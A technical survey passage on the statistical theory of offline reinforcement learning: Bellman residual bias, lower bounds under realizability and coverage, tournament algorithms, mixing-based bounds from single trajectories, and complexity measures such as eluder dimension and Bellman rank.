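The variance is over the next state for a fixed state-action pair, and the expectation is over the pairs in the data. This second term penalizes functions whose values differ between the possible next states, even when those values are correct. Uniform convergence doesn't help, because it only ensures that the averages converge to their expectations for all f at once, and those expectations include the unwanted variance term.

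The penalty can change the learned policy. Suppose an agent makes one choice, without discounting. Action A leads with equal probability to a winning state, which gives a reward of 1, or a losing state, which gives 0. Action B gives a reward of 0.4 for certain. The data cover both actions and both later states equally often. Q* assigns A the value 0.5, and its squared errors add up to 0.25, all from the randomness of A's outcome. Another function assigns 0.75 to the winning state and 0.375 to A, and otherwise agrees with Q*. Its squared errors are 0.0625 for the winning state and 0.141 for A, or 0.203 in total. Minimizing the total error therefore selects this function over Q*, even with unlimited data. Its greedy policy takes B and loses a fifth of the achievable expected reward.

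### Two independent next states

If the data contain two next states s' and s'' for each pair, drawn independently, half the squared difference between their values is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Duan and colleagues subtract it, which with a discount factor gives the loss

(f(s,a) − r − γV(s'))² − ½γ²(V(s') − V(s''))².

In the example, the correction for Q* averages 0.25, which brings its total to zero. The correction for the wrong function averages 0.141, which leaves 0.0625, the true squared residual.

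Minimizing this loss is ordinary empirical risk minimization, and an ordinary guarantee follows. For episodes of H steps, Duan and colleagues measure a function by its Bellman error, the mean squared residual averaged over the steps. With probability at least 1−δ, the minimizer's Bellman error exceeds the smallest in the class by at most a constant times

(sum over the steps of the Rademacher complexities of F and of its maxima) + H² · sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n).

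The theorem holds for any process and any data distribution, even if Q* is far from the class. Coverage matters only when converting the Bellman error ε into a bound on the policy's loss, which is at most 2H√(Cε). Since the complexities typically shrink like n^(−1/2), this bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times the data.

Finding the minimizer of the squared Bellman residual is a separate difficulty. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, study the exact squared residual for linear functions, with no sampling. The maximum over actions makes this objective piecewise quadratic, with one quadratic for each greedy policy, and it is neither convex nor smooth. Lee and Yang prove that a generalized gradient descent method approaches stationary points, whereas projected value iteration may not converge. However, a stationary point need not be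 the minimum.

A simulator can supply a second next state, and so can a system that an operator can return to its earlier condition. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. With a single next state, Duan and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves a comparable guarantee. For every algorithm, sample size n and number of states S, some process and some class of two functions make the expected Bellman error of the output exceed the smaller of the two by at least a constant times

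min(1, √S/n).

With a trillion states, the excess Bellman error may not start to fall until the learner has about a million tuples, even though it has only two functions to choose from. The theorem concerns Bellman error, not reward. Its process has a single action, so every policy is optimal and a bad choice of function does not reduce the reward.

### A second function class

Each tuple has only one next state, so the variance has to be estimated from other tuples. The minimax method from the previous section subtracts the smallest error any function in a second class G achieves on f's labels.

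If G lacks Tf, the subtracted error is too large, so the estimate understates f's Bellman error. In the machine example, FQI with the class {Q*, 0} stays at the zero function forever, although that function's true Bellman error is 0.27. If G is also {Q*, 0}, no member of G predicts the immediate rewards better than the zero function does, so the zero function's estimated Bellman error is 0 and it ties with Q*. Adding T0 to G raises the estimate to 0.27 and breaks the tie.

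G doesn't have to contain the Bellman images of its own members, so {Q*, T0} is enough, whereas making F complete would take an infinite sequence of functions. Duan and colleagues note that completeness in episodic problems means that adding a function at one step requires enlarging the classes at all earlier steps. In Chen and Jiang's theorem for the minimax method, the sample size is the same as for FQI except that ln(|F||G|/δ) replaces ln(|F|/δ). Duan and colleagues bound the method's Bellman error with Rademacher complexities, without requiring F to contain Q*. Their fast-rate version also requires the data to cover the state-action pairs that policies reach from the logged states.

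The learner still has to know enough about the environment to write down G. This is easy with a finite class of candidate environments that includes the true one. Chen and Jiang let F contain the optimal Q-function of each candidate, and let G contain the results of applying each candidate's Bellman operator to each function in F. For a million candidates, ln|F| + ln|G| is less than 42. A learner with a class of environments therefore needs only realizability, meaning that the class contains the true environment. A class of Q-functions doesn't provide this information about transitions.

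### Chen and Jiang's conjecture

In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a bounded concentrability coefficient C are not enough for value-based learning. Under these assumptions, they conjectured, no algorithm that has access to states only through the values of the functions in F would succeed with a number of samples polynomial in the effective horizon, C, ln|F|, 1/ε and 1/δ. They could not prove this, but they explained why two common kinds of proof must fail.

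Proofs of lower bounds in learning theory often hide the true problem among exponentially many candidates. A learner who knows the candidates can still succeed by building G from them, because the logarithm of G's size is only polynomial.

The other kind of proof uses a small process in which every function in the class assigns the same values to some different states. Sutton and Barto used this method to show that Bellman error cannot be learned from data. They gave two small processes that produce the same observations but in which the same function has different Bellman errors. Their class doesn't contain the optimal Q-function. If it did, the states it can't distinguish would have equal optimal values, and the learner could merge them and plan in the merged process, using an amount of data polynomial in the number of states.

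A counterexample therefore needs an enormous state space and so many possible environments that even the logarithm of their number is too large to be a practical sample size.

### Linear classes and errors that grow at every step

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves an exponential lower bound on the number of samples under assumptions that make ordinary linear regression easy. Every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. With n samples, least squares would estimate the weights in a single regression with a squared error of order d/n.

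Their process has H steps. Each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state:

- From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next special state and action 2 to the matching ordinary state. A special state always leads to the next special state.
- The d ordinary state-action pairs have the d unit vectors as features. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the m vectors for action 1, divided by √m.
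- Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, where they pay +1 or −1 with a mean of r₀.

Linearity forces the value of a special state to be √m times the average value of action 1 in the ordinary states of the same step. That average equals the value of the next special state, so values grow by a factor of √m with every step back from the end. The rewards in the special states are chosen to make this consistent. The agent starts in a special state with value r₀·m^(H/2), which is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = m^(−H/2).

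The data contain only ordinary states, so the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes on the order of (d/2)^H samples. With 20 features and 10 steps, the biased coin's mean is 0.00001 and the learner needs about ten billion samples, although the process has only 110 states. Finding a good policy is equally hard, because one can add a first choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering this process.

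Fitted Q-evaluation is unbiased here, but it needs a lot of data because each step back multiplies the random error in its estimate by √m, about 3.2 in the example. Completeness would prevent this, but the linear class is not complete. If a linear function has the value v at the next special state, its Bellman image is v at the ordinary pairs with action 1. A linear image would therefore equal √m·v at the special state, but the actual image there is the reward plus v, which equals √m·v only when v is correct.

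The bound did not settle the conjecture because the logged data never contain a special state. C is therefore infinite, and the difficulty could still come from poor coverage.

### The general lower bound

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For any number of states S ≥ 9 and any γ above 1/2, they construct a family of two-action environments, a class of two functions, and a data distribution with C at most 16. Any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) tuples loses a constant fraction of Vmax in at least one of the environments. This holds even though the class contains the Q-function of every policy.

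The agent makes a single decision that matters. Action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward at every later step. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a large group of states. Foster and colleagues call the states in this subset planted. A planted state leads to X, which pays 1 forever, with probability α, and otherwise to Y, which pays nothing. No policy can reach the unplanted states of the group. They lead to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The reward in Z is α/β, which gives planted and unplanted states exactly the same value. There are two types of environment:

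| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted states in the group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| α, from a planted state to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β, from an unplanted state to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the whole group's transitions to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of the whole group's transitions to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of the whole group's transitions to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

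The wrong action lowers the value by γ²/8 of Vmax. The log covers the start, W, X and Y, and it covers all states in the group uniformly. It never includes Z, but this doesn't raise C because no policy reaches Z. The logged rewards and the overall transition frequencies are the same in both types.

If the log contained only planted states, the share of transitions to X would be α, and a few dozen tuples would be enough to identify it. But the log also contains unplanted states, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, and they make this share unreliable. A tuple from the start reveals a planted state, but it helps only if another tuple begins in that same state. As in the counterexample of Liu and colleagues, such matches become common only after about √S samples. The proof gives a somewhat weaker lower bound of S^(1/3) samples, which is 10,000 for a trillion states, before constants.

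This construction avoids both of Chen and Jiang's obstacles. The number of subsets is exponential in the size of the group, so the logarithm of the number of environments is proportional to the number of states. Yet all environments of the same type share one Q-function, because planted and unplanted states have equal values. The construction needs random transitions, because with deterministic ones the squared residual has no variance term and minimizing it directly succeeds under realizability and bounded C.

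One could object that a log from real decisions never contains unreachable states. Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for logs that mix distributions produced by policies, in which states that policies reach only rarely play the part of the unplanted ones. The number of tuples must then be at least of order

min( S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) ).

This statement is much weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is only 4 at C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, and doesn't reach a million until C = 640.

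### A tournament between pairs of functions

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) had already shown that realizability is sufficient under a stronger kind of coverage. For any state and action, the probability of moving to a next state s' must be at most a constant times the probability of s' in the data. The same bound must hold for the probability of starting in s', and the data must give every action at least some minimum probability in every state. C now stands for the constant divided by that minimum probability. The log of Foster and colleagues violates the condition because unplanted states lead to Z, which the log never contains.

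Their algorithm builds on a special case in which FQI doesn't need completeness. In this case, all functions in F are constant on fixed groups of state-action pairs. A least-squares fit then averages the labels in each group, and averaging can't increase the largest difference between two sets of labels. Each round of FQI is therefore a contraction in the maximum norm, and if F contains Q*, then Q* is the only fixed point.

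For an arbitrary F, one could group the pairs on which every function in F is constant, after rounding. With ten rounded values there could be up to 10^|F| such groups. For two functions there are at most 100. So the algorithm compares functions two at a time:

1. For each ordered pair of functions f and f', round their values and group the state-action pairs on which both are constant.
2. Average the labels r + γ·max f(s',a') within each group, and record the root-mean-square distance between f and these averages.
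3. Give each f the largest distance it received against any f', and return the greedy policy of the function whose largest distance is smallest.

Q* does well in every comparison because each grouping that involves Q* can represent it. A bad function does badly at least once, when it is compared with Q*. Comparisons between two wrong functions do no harm, since they can only increase a wrong function's distance.

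On the machine's class {Q*, 0}, the grouping puts the two repairs in one cell, because Q* is 0.8 for both, and each of the two runs in its own cell. The labels of the zero function average 1 for running a good machine, 0.3 for running a worn one and 0 for the two repairs. With all four pairs equally common, the zero function's distance from these averages is the square root of (1 + 0.09 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.52. The distance of Q* is 0, so the tournament returns Q*, whereas FQI would return the zero function. In the environments of Foster and colleagues, the whole group of planted and unplanted states becomes one cell. Each candidate function's averaged labels then match it exactly in both types of environment, so the tournament ends in a tie.

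Up to logarithmic factors, the number of tuples that suffices is

n = C² · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴ (1−γ)⁸).

For C = 10, a million functions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ samples, ten million times Chen and Jiang's bound for FQI. One factor of 1/ε² comes from the number of groups and the other from ordinary sampling error. The tournament is also slow to compute, since a million functions require a trillion comparisons. Xie and Jiang suggest model selection as a more practical use, such as choosing among 20 Q-functions already produced by other algorithms, which takes 400 comparisons.

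### Whole trajectories

The logs in these lower bounds consist of separate tuples. Real logs often contain whole trajectories, which also show how a state two steps later depends on earlier actions. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that estimating the return of a given policy can still require a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with H. This holds even when one logging policy produces all the trajectories, C is of order H⁵ for all policies, and the class has only two functions, one of which is the evaluated policy's Q-function.

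Their explanation generalizes the tie in the tournament. In a very large state space, the learner sees nearly every state only once. If all functions in F agree on two states, the learner cannot tell them apart and can do no better than merge them. Learning then depends on how well the log covers the states the policy would visit in the merged process, which Jia and colleagues measure with a coefficient called aggregated concentrability. In the environments of Foster and colleagues, the merged process sends the agent to Z with probability 3/8 after action 2, and the log never contains Z, so the coefficient is infinite.

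C can also be exponentially large after merging when a single policy produced the log. Jia and colleagues use a process with three states at each step, where states 1 and 2 are merged because F doesn't separate them. The evaluated policy goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, where it stays from the third step on. State 3 makes up at least half of the log, so the true C is only of order H³. The logging policy almost always takes a different action, which roughly halves the share of states 1 and 2 at every step but keeps state 1 at least (H−1)/3 times as common as state 2. In the merged process, the evaluated policy therefore stays in this pair of states with probability at least (H−1)/(H+2) per step. With 20 steps, its probability of being there at step 10 is at least 11%, compared with at most 0.1% in the log.

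Jia and colleagues turn any such example into a family of evaluation problems in which the number of tuples the learner needs is at least proportional to the aggregated coefficient divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that an adapted version of the tournament succeeds when the number of tuples is that coefficient times H⁶·ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴.

If the data contained whole trajectories, a learner could identify the environment in this family from the distribution of states two steps after a pair of actions. Copying every step of the process K times prevents this. In the copies, action 1 keeps the state unchanged and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the log's distribution for that step. A logging policy that chooses between them at random almost always takes action 2 at least once. With K = 11, the chance that it never does is 1 in 1,024. Each fresh draw makes later states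 independent of earlier ones, so a trajectory carries little more information than separate tuples do. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so the copies don't affect its return.

The theorem covers evaluating a fixed policy, and its class is only guaranteed to contain that policy's Q-function. Trajectories do help under stronger assumptions. *A Tutorial* lists a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues showing that polynomially many trajectories are enough to find a good policy when every policy's Q-function is linear in known features and C is bounded for all policies.

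### Knowing where the policy goes

All these lower bounds apply to learners given only F, and a different kind of information can replace completeness. The weighted fitted Q-evaluation that van der Laan and Kallus published in December 2025 weights each tuple by the ratio of the evaluated policy's visit frequency to the log's. They fit this ratio by regression on the same log and prove a guarantee for the whole procedure. The guarantee holds if the log covers the policy, one convex class contains the policy's Q-function, and another class contains the ratio. The minimax method instead needs a class that contains the image Tf of every function f in F.

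The guarantee is compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. Suppose the weights count visits from the process's own starting state, as the contraction argument allows. For a policy that takes action 2, the correct weights are then zero on all unplanted states, so the learner can read α directly from the weighted transitions to X. But each possible hidden subset has its own correct weights. If the group has a million states, half of them planted, a class containing all of these weights has a log size of about 693,000, so the data requirement still grows with the number of states. The method is useful when the learner has substantial prior knowledge of which states the policy visits.

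In February 2026, Liu and colleagues analysed three ways to get accurate value estimates from logs that cover only an optimal policy: ratio classes, completeness, and low Bellman rank, which is a structural condition from the theory of learners that explore. They prove that low Bellman rank is not enough with ordinary tuples and the usual definition of coverage. The log must be collected by what they call double policy sampling, and it must satisfy a different coverage condition based on features of policies. Relaxing either requirement makes the problem unlearnable again.

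## Data from trajectories and from a learner that explores

The FQI bounds so far assume independent tuples, with states drawn from μ. A real log is usually a long record of one system, in which each tuple's next state is the following tuple's state. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities don't apply directly to such a record. If the influence of the past fades quickly enough, a proof can still use them, but the resulting bound requires more data. If the learner chooses actions as it goes, that influence may never fade, and the proofs need other tools.

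### β-mixing and blocks

A process is β-mixing if its distant future is nearly independent of its past. The coefficient for a gap of m steps is

β_m = max over t of E[ max over B of |P(B | steps 1 to t) − P(B)| ],

where B runs over all events that concern only step t+m and later. The process is β-mixing if β_m tends to 0 as m grows.

If the operator of the machine from the first section runs or repairs it at random, β_m is (4/9)·4^(−m) once the process has settled, so the machine's condition is almost independent of its condition five days earlier. A machine that changed condition with probability 0.005 a day in either direction would have β_m = ½·0.99^m, which is still 0.18 after a hundred days. Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, use the extreme case, where every state in the log is a copy of the first, to show that learning can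 be impossible without any mixing condition.

The standard way to exploit mixing is blocking, which Sergei Bernstein used in 1927 and Bin Yu developed for uniform convergence in 1994:

1. Cut the trajectory into 2m consecutive blocks of a steps each.
2. Set every other block aside, so that the remaining m blocks lie a steps apart.
3. Replace these m blocks with independent blocks that have the same internal distribution. Replacing one block changes the probability of any event by at most β_a, so replacing all of them changes it by at most m·β_a.
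4. Treat the average over each block as a single example, and apply an inequality for independent data to the m averages.
5. Repeat the argument for the blocks set aside, and add up the failure probabilities.

Suppose a log has a million steps and β_a = exp(−a/100). Blocks of 500 steps give m = 1,000 blocks in each half of the log and a blocking error of 1,000 × exp(−5) = 6.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Bringing m·β_a below 0.01 requires blocks of about 1,075 steps, which leaves about 465 nearly independent blocks. Counting the error for both halves raises the block length to about 1,140 steps and leaves 439 blocks in each half.

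The effective sample size is therefore about 465 rather than a million. Part of this loss comes from real dependence in the data. If a quantity's correlation with its value a steps earlier is exp(−a/100), its average over a million steps varies as much as an average of about 5,000 independent values. The remaining factor of about ten comes from the proof, which requires gaps long enough to make the dependence negligible, not just weak.

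In the single-round bound for a million functions, 17,900 independent tuples keep the root-mean-square error below a tenth of Vmax. Bernstein's inequality applies equally well to block averages, because averaging over a block preserves the mean of the excess loss and never raises its variance. The log must then supply 17,900 blocks. At the same decay, each block must have about 1,440 steps, so the trajectory needs about 52 million steps.

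### Bounds from a single trajectory

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy from one trajectory in a continuous state space. Their algorithm is a relative of FQI. Each round takes the greedy policy π of the previous Q-function and estimates the Q-function of π. It chooses the f that minimizes

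(error of f on the labels r + γ·f(s',π(s'))) − (smallest error of any h in the class on the same labels).

The subtraction removes the label noise, as in the minimax method for Bellman residuals. The algorithm weights each squared error by 1/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the logging policy, so that actions the logging policy often chooses don't dominate the fit. For linear functions, the algorithm is the same as least-squares policy iteration (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003).

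The proof needs a separate capacity measure because the labels contain f(s',π(s')). The policy π switches actions wherever two of the previous round's functions cross, so this expression can switch between functions from one state to the next. The VC-crossing dimension measures how complicated these boundaries can be. It is the VC dimension of the collection of sets {s : f₁(s) ≥ f₂(s)} over all pairs of functions in the class. For linear functions it equals the number of weights, but some classes of smooth, monotone functions on [0,1] have finite pseudo-dimension and infinite VC-crossing dimension.

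The bound uses the combined dimension 3M·V₊ + M(M−1)·V×, where M is the number of actions, V₊ is the pseudo-dimension and V× is the VC-crossing dimension. With ten features per action, the combined dimension is 80 for two actions and 1,200 for ten. In FQI, by contrast, the labels contain only a maximum over actions, and the capacity term depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions.

The theorem assumes that the trajectory has reached its steady state, that the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, and that β_m is at most a constant times exp(−b·m^κ). Apart from approximation error and the error from stopping early, the loss is then of order

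( (V·ln N + ln(K/δ))^(1+1/κ) / N )^(1/4),

where N is the length of the trajectory, V the combined dimension and K the number of rounds. Reusing the log in all rounds costs only the ln K. If β_m falls only like a power of m, this type of bound shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

Antos and colleagues regard the exponent 1/4 as an artifact of the proof, which uses a uniform convergence bound of Pollard's type and so gets the slow rate for squared error. They expect another technique would give a rate of N^(−1/2), but with a slightly larger multiple of the approximation error.

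The paper on continuous actions, from the same year, contains the first finite-sample analysis of FQI itself. When there are infinitely many actions, taking the maximum over actions can turn even a simple class F into a class of unlimited capacity. For example, let states and actions both be the positive integers, list all finite sets of states as S₁, S₂, …, and let Q_i(s,a) be 1 if a = i and s is in S_i, and 0 otherwise. This class has pseudo-dimension 1, but the maximum of Q_i over actions is the indicator function of S_i, and these indicators shatter every finite set of states. The paper's algorithm therefore replaces the exact maximum with a search through a policy class of limited capacity.

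The rate also gets worse, because least squares controls the average error over actions, while a greedy policy can pick the action with the largest error. If the error has height h at one action and its slope is at most L, it must stay above a pyramid with height h and a base of width proportional to h/L. With d action dimensions, the pyramid's volume is proportional to h^(d+1). The largest error can therefore be on the order of the average error raised to the power 1/(d+1), so with one action dimension, N^(−1/4) becomes N^(−1/8).

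The average-reward analysis by Lee and Ryu (2025) uses the same mixing assumption and shows how much the choice of inequality matters. Without discounting, plain value iteration may never converge, so their algorithm multiplies the fit of round k by k/(k+2), a step called anchoring. After K rounds, the error is of order 1/K plus K times the largest regression error. A loss of ε therefore requires about 1/ε rounds and regression errors of about ε², or ε⁴ when squared.

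The labels in round k can be as large as k times the maximum reward. For independent tuples, Bernstein's inequality gives a squared error of order K²/n, so n must be about 1/ε⁶. For one trajectory, the proof uses blocking with Hoeffding's inequality and gets a squared error of order K²/√n, so n must be about 1/ε¹². Subtracting a constant from the estimate in every round keeps the labels bounded and reduces the required n to about 1/ε⁴ for independent tuples and 1/ε⁸ for one trajectory. The exponent is twice as large for one trajectory because of Hoeffding's inequality, since blocking alone adds only a logarithmic factor when mixing is exponential.

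*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) extends FQI to actions that are whole curves, such as a robot's movement over the next second. It assumes N independent trajectories of T steps each. The transitions within each trajectory must be β-mixing at an exponential rate, but their distribution may change over time and differ between trajectories. Mixing allows the convergence rates to depend on the total number of steps, n = NT, even when the data consist of a few long trajectories.

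Curves have no probability density, so a policy may choose actions unlike anything in the log. Lin and colleagues assume that an error e on the logged actions implies an error of at most order e^ϑ on the policy's actions, for some ϑ between 0 and 1. With kernel regression and a class of small capacity, the loss relative to the best smooth policy shrinks at the rate n^(−ϑ/4). They verify all the conditions in a two-state problem, even though every action a policy can choose there lies at a positive distance from all logged actions. In that problem ϑ is 8/9, so the rate is n^(−2/9).

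The table compares these rates, leaving out logarithmic factors, approximation error and the error from stopping early:

| Analysis | Data | Loss shrinks like | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang, FQI | independent tuples | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Antos and colleagues, fitted policy iteration | one trajectory | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Antos and colleagues, FQI, one action dimension | one trajectory | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
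| Lee and Ryu, average reward | independent tuples | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Lee and Ryu, average reward | one trajectory | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| Lee and Ryu, with bounded labels | independent tuples | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Lee and Ryu, with bounded labels | one trajectory | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| Lin and colleagues, two states | many trajectories | n^(−2/9) | 23 times |
| Lin and colleagues, neural network, finitely many states | many trajectories | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
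| Lin and colleagues, neural network, continuous states | many trajectories | n^(−1/14) | 16,384 times |

### Dependence as a one-time cost

For squared error, dependence between samples need not shrink the effective sample size once the log is long enough. Ziemann and Tu (2022) prove this in *Learning with little mixing* for regressions in which the function class contains the true function and the noise has mean zero given the past. Their theorem concerns general time series, but a round of FQI with a fixed previous estimate g meets both conditions, because Bellman completeness puts the true function Tg in F and the Markov property gives the noise W_t = y_t − Tg(s_t,a_t) mean zero given the past.

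The proof starts from the fact that f_k fits the labels at least as well as Tg does. Expanding the squares gives

Σ (f_k − Tg)²(s_t,a_t) ≤ 2 Σ W_t · (f_k − Tg)(s_t,a_t).

If we replace f_k with any fixed function, the terms on the right are uncorrelated however strongly the states depend on each other, because each W_t averages to zero given everything up to step t. Mixing matters only on the left, where the proof must show that the sum over the observed states isn't much smaller than its expected value. This is easier than bounding the sum from both sides, since its terms are squares and a few very large ones can only help.

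The remaining danger is a function that is nonzero only in rare states that the trajectory may miss. Ziemann and Tu exclude it with a condition called trajectory hypercontractivity:

average of E f⁴ ≤ C · (average of E f²)^α, with α greater than 1.

The averages are over the steps, and f is the difference between a candidate and the true function. Any class on a finite set of inputs satisfies the condition with α = 2 and C = 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of any input. Under the condition, the error has the same order as with independent data, plus a term that shrinks exponentially in the length of the trajectory when α = 2. The time until this term becomes negligible is called the burn-in.

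The burn-in can be long. For the machine that changes condition with probability 0.005 a day, C is 2 if we consider only functions of its condition. The theorem's measure of dependence is then about 40,000, and the extra term falls by a factor of e only every 640,000 days. A million-day log is still well inside the burn-in, so blocking may give the better bound.

If the class does not contain the true function, the noise no longer has mean zero given the input, and the argument fails. Ziemann and Tu cite a lower bound that Nagaraj and colleagues proved in 2020, which shows that linear regression without realizability unavoidably loses effective samples on some processes. In FQI, violating completeness can therefore also reduce the effective sample size.

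*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) combines blocking with Bernstein's inequality to handle regression without realizability. Suppose a million fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, are grouped into blocks of 1,075 as if they might be dependent. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 930 block averages, bounds the overall average by 0.080 with probability 0.95. The paper's form of Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of 0.0035 + 0.0043. The first term depends on the actual variance of a block's sum, so for these flips it is the same as it would be without blocking. Only the second term depends on the block length, and it shrinks like 1/n. With a hundred million flips, the two terms are 0.00035 and 0.00004.

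Extending this to a whole class requires two conditions. The class must be convex or contain the true function, and a function with a small root-mean-square value must not have high, rare peaks. Finite classes, linear functions of well-behaved features and bounded classes of smooth functions qualify. Regression trees that can split anywhere fail both the second condition and the condition of Ziemann and Tu, because two trees with nearly the same split differ by a fixed amount on a tiny set of states.

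The result is consistent with the 2020 lower bound because the variance in the leading term includes correlations between errors at different times. Strong correlations increase the variance, so more data are needed for the same accuracy. The burn-in is again substantial. For linear regression with d features, it grows like k²·(d + ln(1/δ)), where k is the block length. With ten features, δ = 0.05 and k = 1,075, this is about 15 million steps before constants.

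### When the learner chooses the data

A learner that explores chooses its next policy using all its past data. If an action happens to give low rewards the first few times, the learner may avoid it for the rest of the run, so the data at step one million can still depend on what happened at step three. No gap between blocks makes them independent, and the data don't come from a fixed distribution μ.

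The label noise still has the property that Ziemann and Tu use. However the learner chose (s_t,a_t), the environment draws the reward and the next state afresh, so for a fixed g the noise has mean zero given the past. Such a sequence is called a martingale difference sequence. Kazuoki Azuma showed in 1967 that Hoeffding's inequality holds for these sequences. If each value lies in a fixed interval of length 1, the average of n of them exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The proof bounds the expected exponential of the sum by conditioning on everything before the last value, bounding that value's factor, and repeating the step for the earlier values. David Freedman extended Bernstein's inequality to these sequences in 1975.

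For finite classes, the analysis of a single round therefore goes through almost unchanged. With probability at least 1−δ, every least-squares fit f_k to labels computed from a function g satisfies

Σ (f_k − Tg)²(s_t,a_t) ≤ constant · Vmax² · ln(|F||G|/δ),

where G contains every g that the learner might use, and F contains Tg for each of them. The sum runs over the points that the learner has already visited. It replaces the average under μ, and there is no concentrability coefficient to convert it into an error at the next point.

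Exploration can make the set G too large. Exploring algorithms usually add a bonus to the estimated value wherever the data leave it uncertain, to draw the greedy policy there. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) defines the bonus at (s,a) as the largest difference f(s,a) − f'(s,a) between two functions that both fit the data well. Because this bonus depends on all the data, the number of possible bonus functions after n steps may be exponential in n. Then ln|G| could grow as fast as the data, and the bound would never shrink. The algorithm therefore computes the bonus from a small sample of the past data, favouring points where functions in F can differ most relative to their differences on the rest of the data. It also rounds the sampled points to a finite grid. Because the targets now include bonuses, the theorem assumes that F contains the Bellman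 image of every bounded function, which is stronger than completeness.

### Why VC dimension is no longer enough

For infinite function classes, the proof for supervised learning randomly swaps examples between two independent samples, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When the learner chooses its own data, changing one example can change all the later ones, so swapping no longer preserves the joint distribution in general.

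Uniform convergence can fail when inputs depend on earlier labels, even for threshold functions on the real line, which have VC dimension 1. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, so that every function has an error rate of 1/2, and the inputs follow a binary search on [0,1], moving right after a label of 1 and left after a label of 0. After 20 steps, an interval of width 2^(−20) remains, and any threshold inside it matches all 20 labels. However long the search continues, some threshold fits every label. Proofs for exploring learners avoid this failure by covering the function class in the maximum norm before any data arrive. Threshold functions have no finite cover in that norm, so these proofs don't apply to them.

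A small cover of F does not guarantee that a learner can explore with little data. Suppose an agent makes one decision among a million actions, and F contains the zero function and, for each action, the function that is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. The logarithm of the class size is only 14. In supervised learning with inputs spread evenly over the actions, every function in F has an error of at most two in a million, so even the zero function is nearly perfect. But if one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, a learner needs about half a million tries on average to find the rewarding action.

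The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this difficulty. A point x is ε-independent of earlier points x₁, …, x_n if two functions in F exist with

sqrt( Σ (f(x_i) − f'(x_i))² ) ≤ ε but |f(x) − f'(x)| > ε.

A point x is ε'-independent of the points before it if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all those points and still differ by more than ε' at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is ε'-independent of the points before it, for a single ε' ≥ ε. In the example with a million actions, it is a million, since two functions can agree on all the actions tried so far and differ on the next. For the threshold functions, it is infinite.

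Linear functions of d features are the friendly case. Suppose feature vectors φ have length at most 1, and let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all points visited so far. The uncertainty of a least-squares prediction at a new point is then proportional to sqrt(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). Visiting the point multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so every visit to an uncertain point makes the determinant grow noticeably. After n steps the determinant is at most (1 + n/d)^d, which limits how often this can happen:

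Σ φ_tᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ_t ≤ 2d·ln(1 + n/d),

where Λ_t is the matrix just before step t. With ten features and a million steps, the sum is at most 230. At most 23,000 of the million steps can therefore have φᵀΛ⁻¹φ above 0.01, whatever the learner does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots add up to at most sqrt(230n), which is the source of the √n in many bounds on an exploring learner's total loss. The eluder dimension of this class is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, so for linear functions it hardly differs from the pseudo-dimension.

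The bonus is also easy to handle in the linear case, because it depends on the data only through a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix, which has 55 free entries. The functions in G then have 65 parameters instead of 10, no matter how long the learner runs.

### Bellman rank

The eluder dimension depends on F alone. Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed a measure in 2017 that also takes the environment into account. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation*, state it as follows. For functions f and g in F, follow the greedy policy of g up to step h, then take the action that f prefers, and let E(f,g,h) be the average of

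f(s_h,a_h) − r_h − max over a of f(s_{h+1},a).

For each step h, these numbers form a table with one row for every g and one column for every f. The Bellman rank is the smallest M for which each entry in every such table can be written as an inner product of two vectors of length M, one depending only on g and the other only on f.

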